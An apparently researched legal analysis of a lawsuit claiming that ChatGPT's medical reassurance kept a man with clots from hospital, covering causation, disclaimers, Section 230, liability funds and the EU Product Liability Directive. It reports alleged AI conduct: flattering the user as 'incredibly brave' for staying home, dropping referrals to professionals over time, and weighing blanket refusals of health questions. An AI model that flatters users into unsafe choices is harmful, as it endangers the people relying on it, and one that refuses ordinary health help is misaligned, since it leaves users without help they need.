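| It kept him from care | It called his recovery at home "incredibly brave" when he mentioned his church's doubts | His message shows that he knew others thought he should be in hospital |
| Earlier care would have saved him | The log dates his symptoms over five weeks | Emergency staff found him stable on 8 June, and no message can show what a scan would have found |

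The warning claim depends on whether he would have obeyed a warning. He alleges that the only label read "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." and that ChatGPT often advised him to see a professional at first but stopped as he used it more. A general label does little to counter a specific reassurance about his pain. But if people at his church could not persuade him to go to hospital, OpenAI can argue that a longer label would not have either. His best reply is that he trusted ChatGPT more than he trusted them, so he would have listened to a warning from ChatGPT itself.

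Causation may be the hardest part of his case. The complaint contains two explanations of how the AI harmed him. The first is that it kept him immobile and this caused the clots, which is what his doctors thought had happened. The second is that small clots were already causing his dizziness, and the AI kept him from getting the tests that would have found them. His doctors thought this was also possible.

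The two explanations partly conflict. If a clot caused the dizziness of 4 June, the later weeks in the recliner can't have caused that clot. He could still argue that the rest made an existing problem worse while the advice delayed its discovery. For the delay, California courts would expect evidence that earlier treatment would probably have prevented the injury, so a lost chance of less than 50% is not enough.

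A jury could also find him partly at fault. In California, that would reduce his award but not cancel it. If his losses came to $1 million and the jury put 40% of the fault on him, he would receive $600,000. OpenAI may also want to know who prescribed the drugs he discussed with ChatGPT, because a clinician who saw him that summer would have had a chance to notice the clots.

According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026), Winters argues that ChatGPT crossed from giving information into practising medicine. One of the two laws he relies on, California's ban on AI that poses as a licensed clinician, took effect in January 2026, almost six months after his embolism, which leaves the general ban on practising without a licence. If a court found that OpenAI had broken that ban, the company would have to prove that it had taken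 due care, but Winters would still have to prove causation.

His consumer protection claim is stronger than most free users' would be, because he bought a subscription in June 2025 and can ask for that money back. His lawyers also argue that he paid with his data, since OpenAI can use it to train its models. Free users would probably have to rely on the data argument alone.

The complaint also alleges that on 29 October 2025 OpenAI changed its policy to bar users from getting personalised medical advice without a licensed professional. Ten weeks later the company announced ChatGPT Health. California courts don't accept a precaution taken after the harm as proof of negligence, but they can consider one in a strict liability claim.

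### Disclaimers and other defences

In its 2025 terms for American users, OpenAI told them not to treat answers as a substitute for professional advice. The terms also sent most disputes to a private arbitrator and limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the past year, so the limit for a free user was $100.

The limit probably wouldn't survive in a case of serious injury. In 1963 California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a charitable research hospital had made a patient sign on admission, because people who need care can't bargain over such terms. Companies also can't use a contract to avoid strict liability for injuring consumers. The arbitration clause is a bigger obstacle for plaintiffs, because American courts usually enforce such clauses and an arbitrator's decision would set no precedent.

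A disclaimer can still matter as evidence. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT had falsely linked a radio host, Mark Walters, to embezzlement. The court relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings that it could be wrong. However, Walters was suing for defamation, and the journalist who received the false answer had not believed it. Patients who sue over medical advice will usually have believed the answer and acted on it.

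OpenAI can also argue that it didn't know enough to have a duty. In a Florida suit over a mass shooting, it says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This argument would be less convincing against Winters, who had typed in his symptoms and was the person at risk. OpenAI could reply that no human had read his messages.

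The company may claim that the First Amendment protects chatbot answers as speech. The victim's widow disputes this in the Florida suit, as Law360 reports in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The judge in the Character.AI case declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Winning that point might not settle a medical case, because doctors also give advice in words and patients can sue them over it.

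Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for content that others provide. It helps a search engine that links to a bad medical page. It looks like a weak defence for ChatGPT, which composes its own answers, and the two lawmakers who wrote it have said that it does not cover generative AI. Google's AI Overviews are a less clear case because they summarise other people's pages.

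### Who should bear the cost

Vaidya reports that provider groups asked the FDA to make developers responsible for generative AI devices. These groups have an obvious interest in the outcome, since doctors would otherwise face the claims, but their argument is sound because a clinic can't test a model the way its developer can. The argument is stronger still for a free chatbot, where the only other person who could bear the loss is the patient.

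The RISE Act, a US Senate bill from June 2025, would shield developers from liability when a professional uses their tool, provided they have published the model's design and limitations. Patients who consult a chatbot on their own have no professional to sue.

Pusateri's main argument against liability is that suits like Winters's risk "getting in the way of people accessing powerful new tools". This is a serious objection for free products, which earn little per user. Suppose that each week ChatGPT's advice seriously harmed one in a million of its 300 million weekly health users, and that OpenAI paid each person harmed $1 million. OpenAI would pay 15,600 people a total of $15.6 billion a year, or $52 per user. Someone who pays $20 a month brings in enough to cover this, but a free user almost certainly doesn't. If the advice harmed one in 100 million, the cost would be about 52 cents per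 user a year, which a free service could absorb.

Both rates are invented, and actual payments would be much lower because most injured people never sue. Still, the sums show that the argument about access depends on the rate of harm. OpenAI is better placed than anyone to measure that rate, and liability would give it a reason to do so.

Liability could also lead companies to refuse health questions. A user who follows bad advice may sue, but if a chatbot refuses to discuss a swollen leg and the user then dies of a clot, there is unlikely to be a case. Winters himself wants the court to order automatic refusals of requests for diagnosis or treatment, and to pause ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe. The audit seems a much better idea, since it would leave the help available if the product passed.

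The United States has handled a similar problem with vaccines, which help many people and seriously injure a few. A small tax on each dose pays for a federal fund, and injured people can claim from it without proving that anyone was at fault. A similar fund for free medical AI could pay people like Winters without shutting down the service. The fund would still need a way to decide which injuries the AI caused, and this is harder with advice than with an injection.

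### The European Union's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI that runs in the cloud, and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove carelessness. The directive has several features that would have helped Winters:

- Companies can't exclude or limit their liability by contract, so a $100 cap would have no effect.
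- A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.
- A company remains liable for defects that come from updates under its control.

The directive applies to products that a business supplies free of charge, and its introductory text treats software that people get in exchange for personal data as commercial. It exempts free and open-source software only if nobody supplies it as part of a business. The directive applies whether or not a product is a medical device, so the maker of a general chatbot could be liable even if no device regulator had ever reviewed it. As in California, the user's own fault can reduce the award.

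The main uncertainty is again whether medical advice counts as information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader had a bad skin reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's introductory text keeps this distinction by excluding information, such as the content of an e-book. A claimant would therefore have to argue that the fault lay in the software that produced the advice. This argument is stronger against a chatbot than against a newspaper, because the software's purpose is to produce answers, but no court has decided it under the new rules.

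Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, and whether that directive covers software has long been disputed. The date will be awkward to apply to a chatbot that changes every few months, because the new directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one. A major model update after 9 December could therefore bring an existing service under the new directive, while a minor one might not.

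Member states have to write the directive into national law by the same date. The German government approved its bill in December 2025. If a country is late, a patient there can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. They would have to sue under existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the national wording allows, or seek compensation from the state for the delay.
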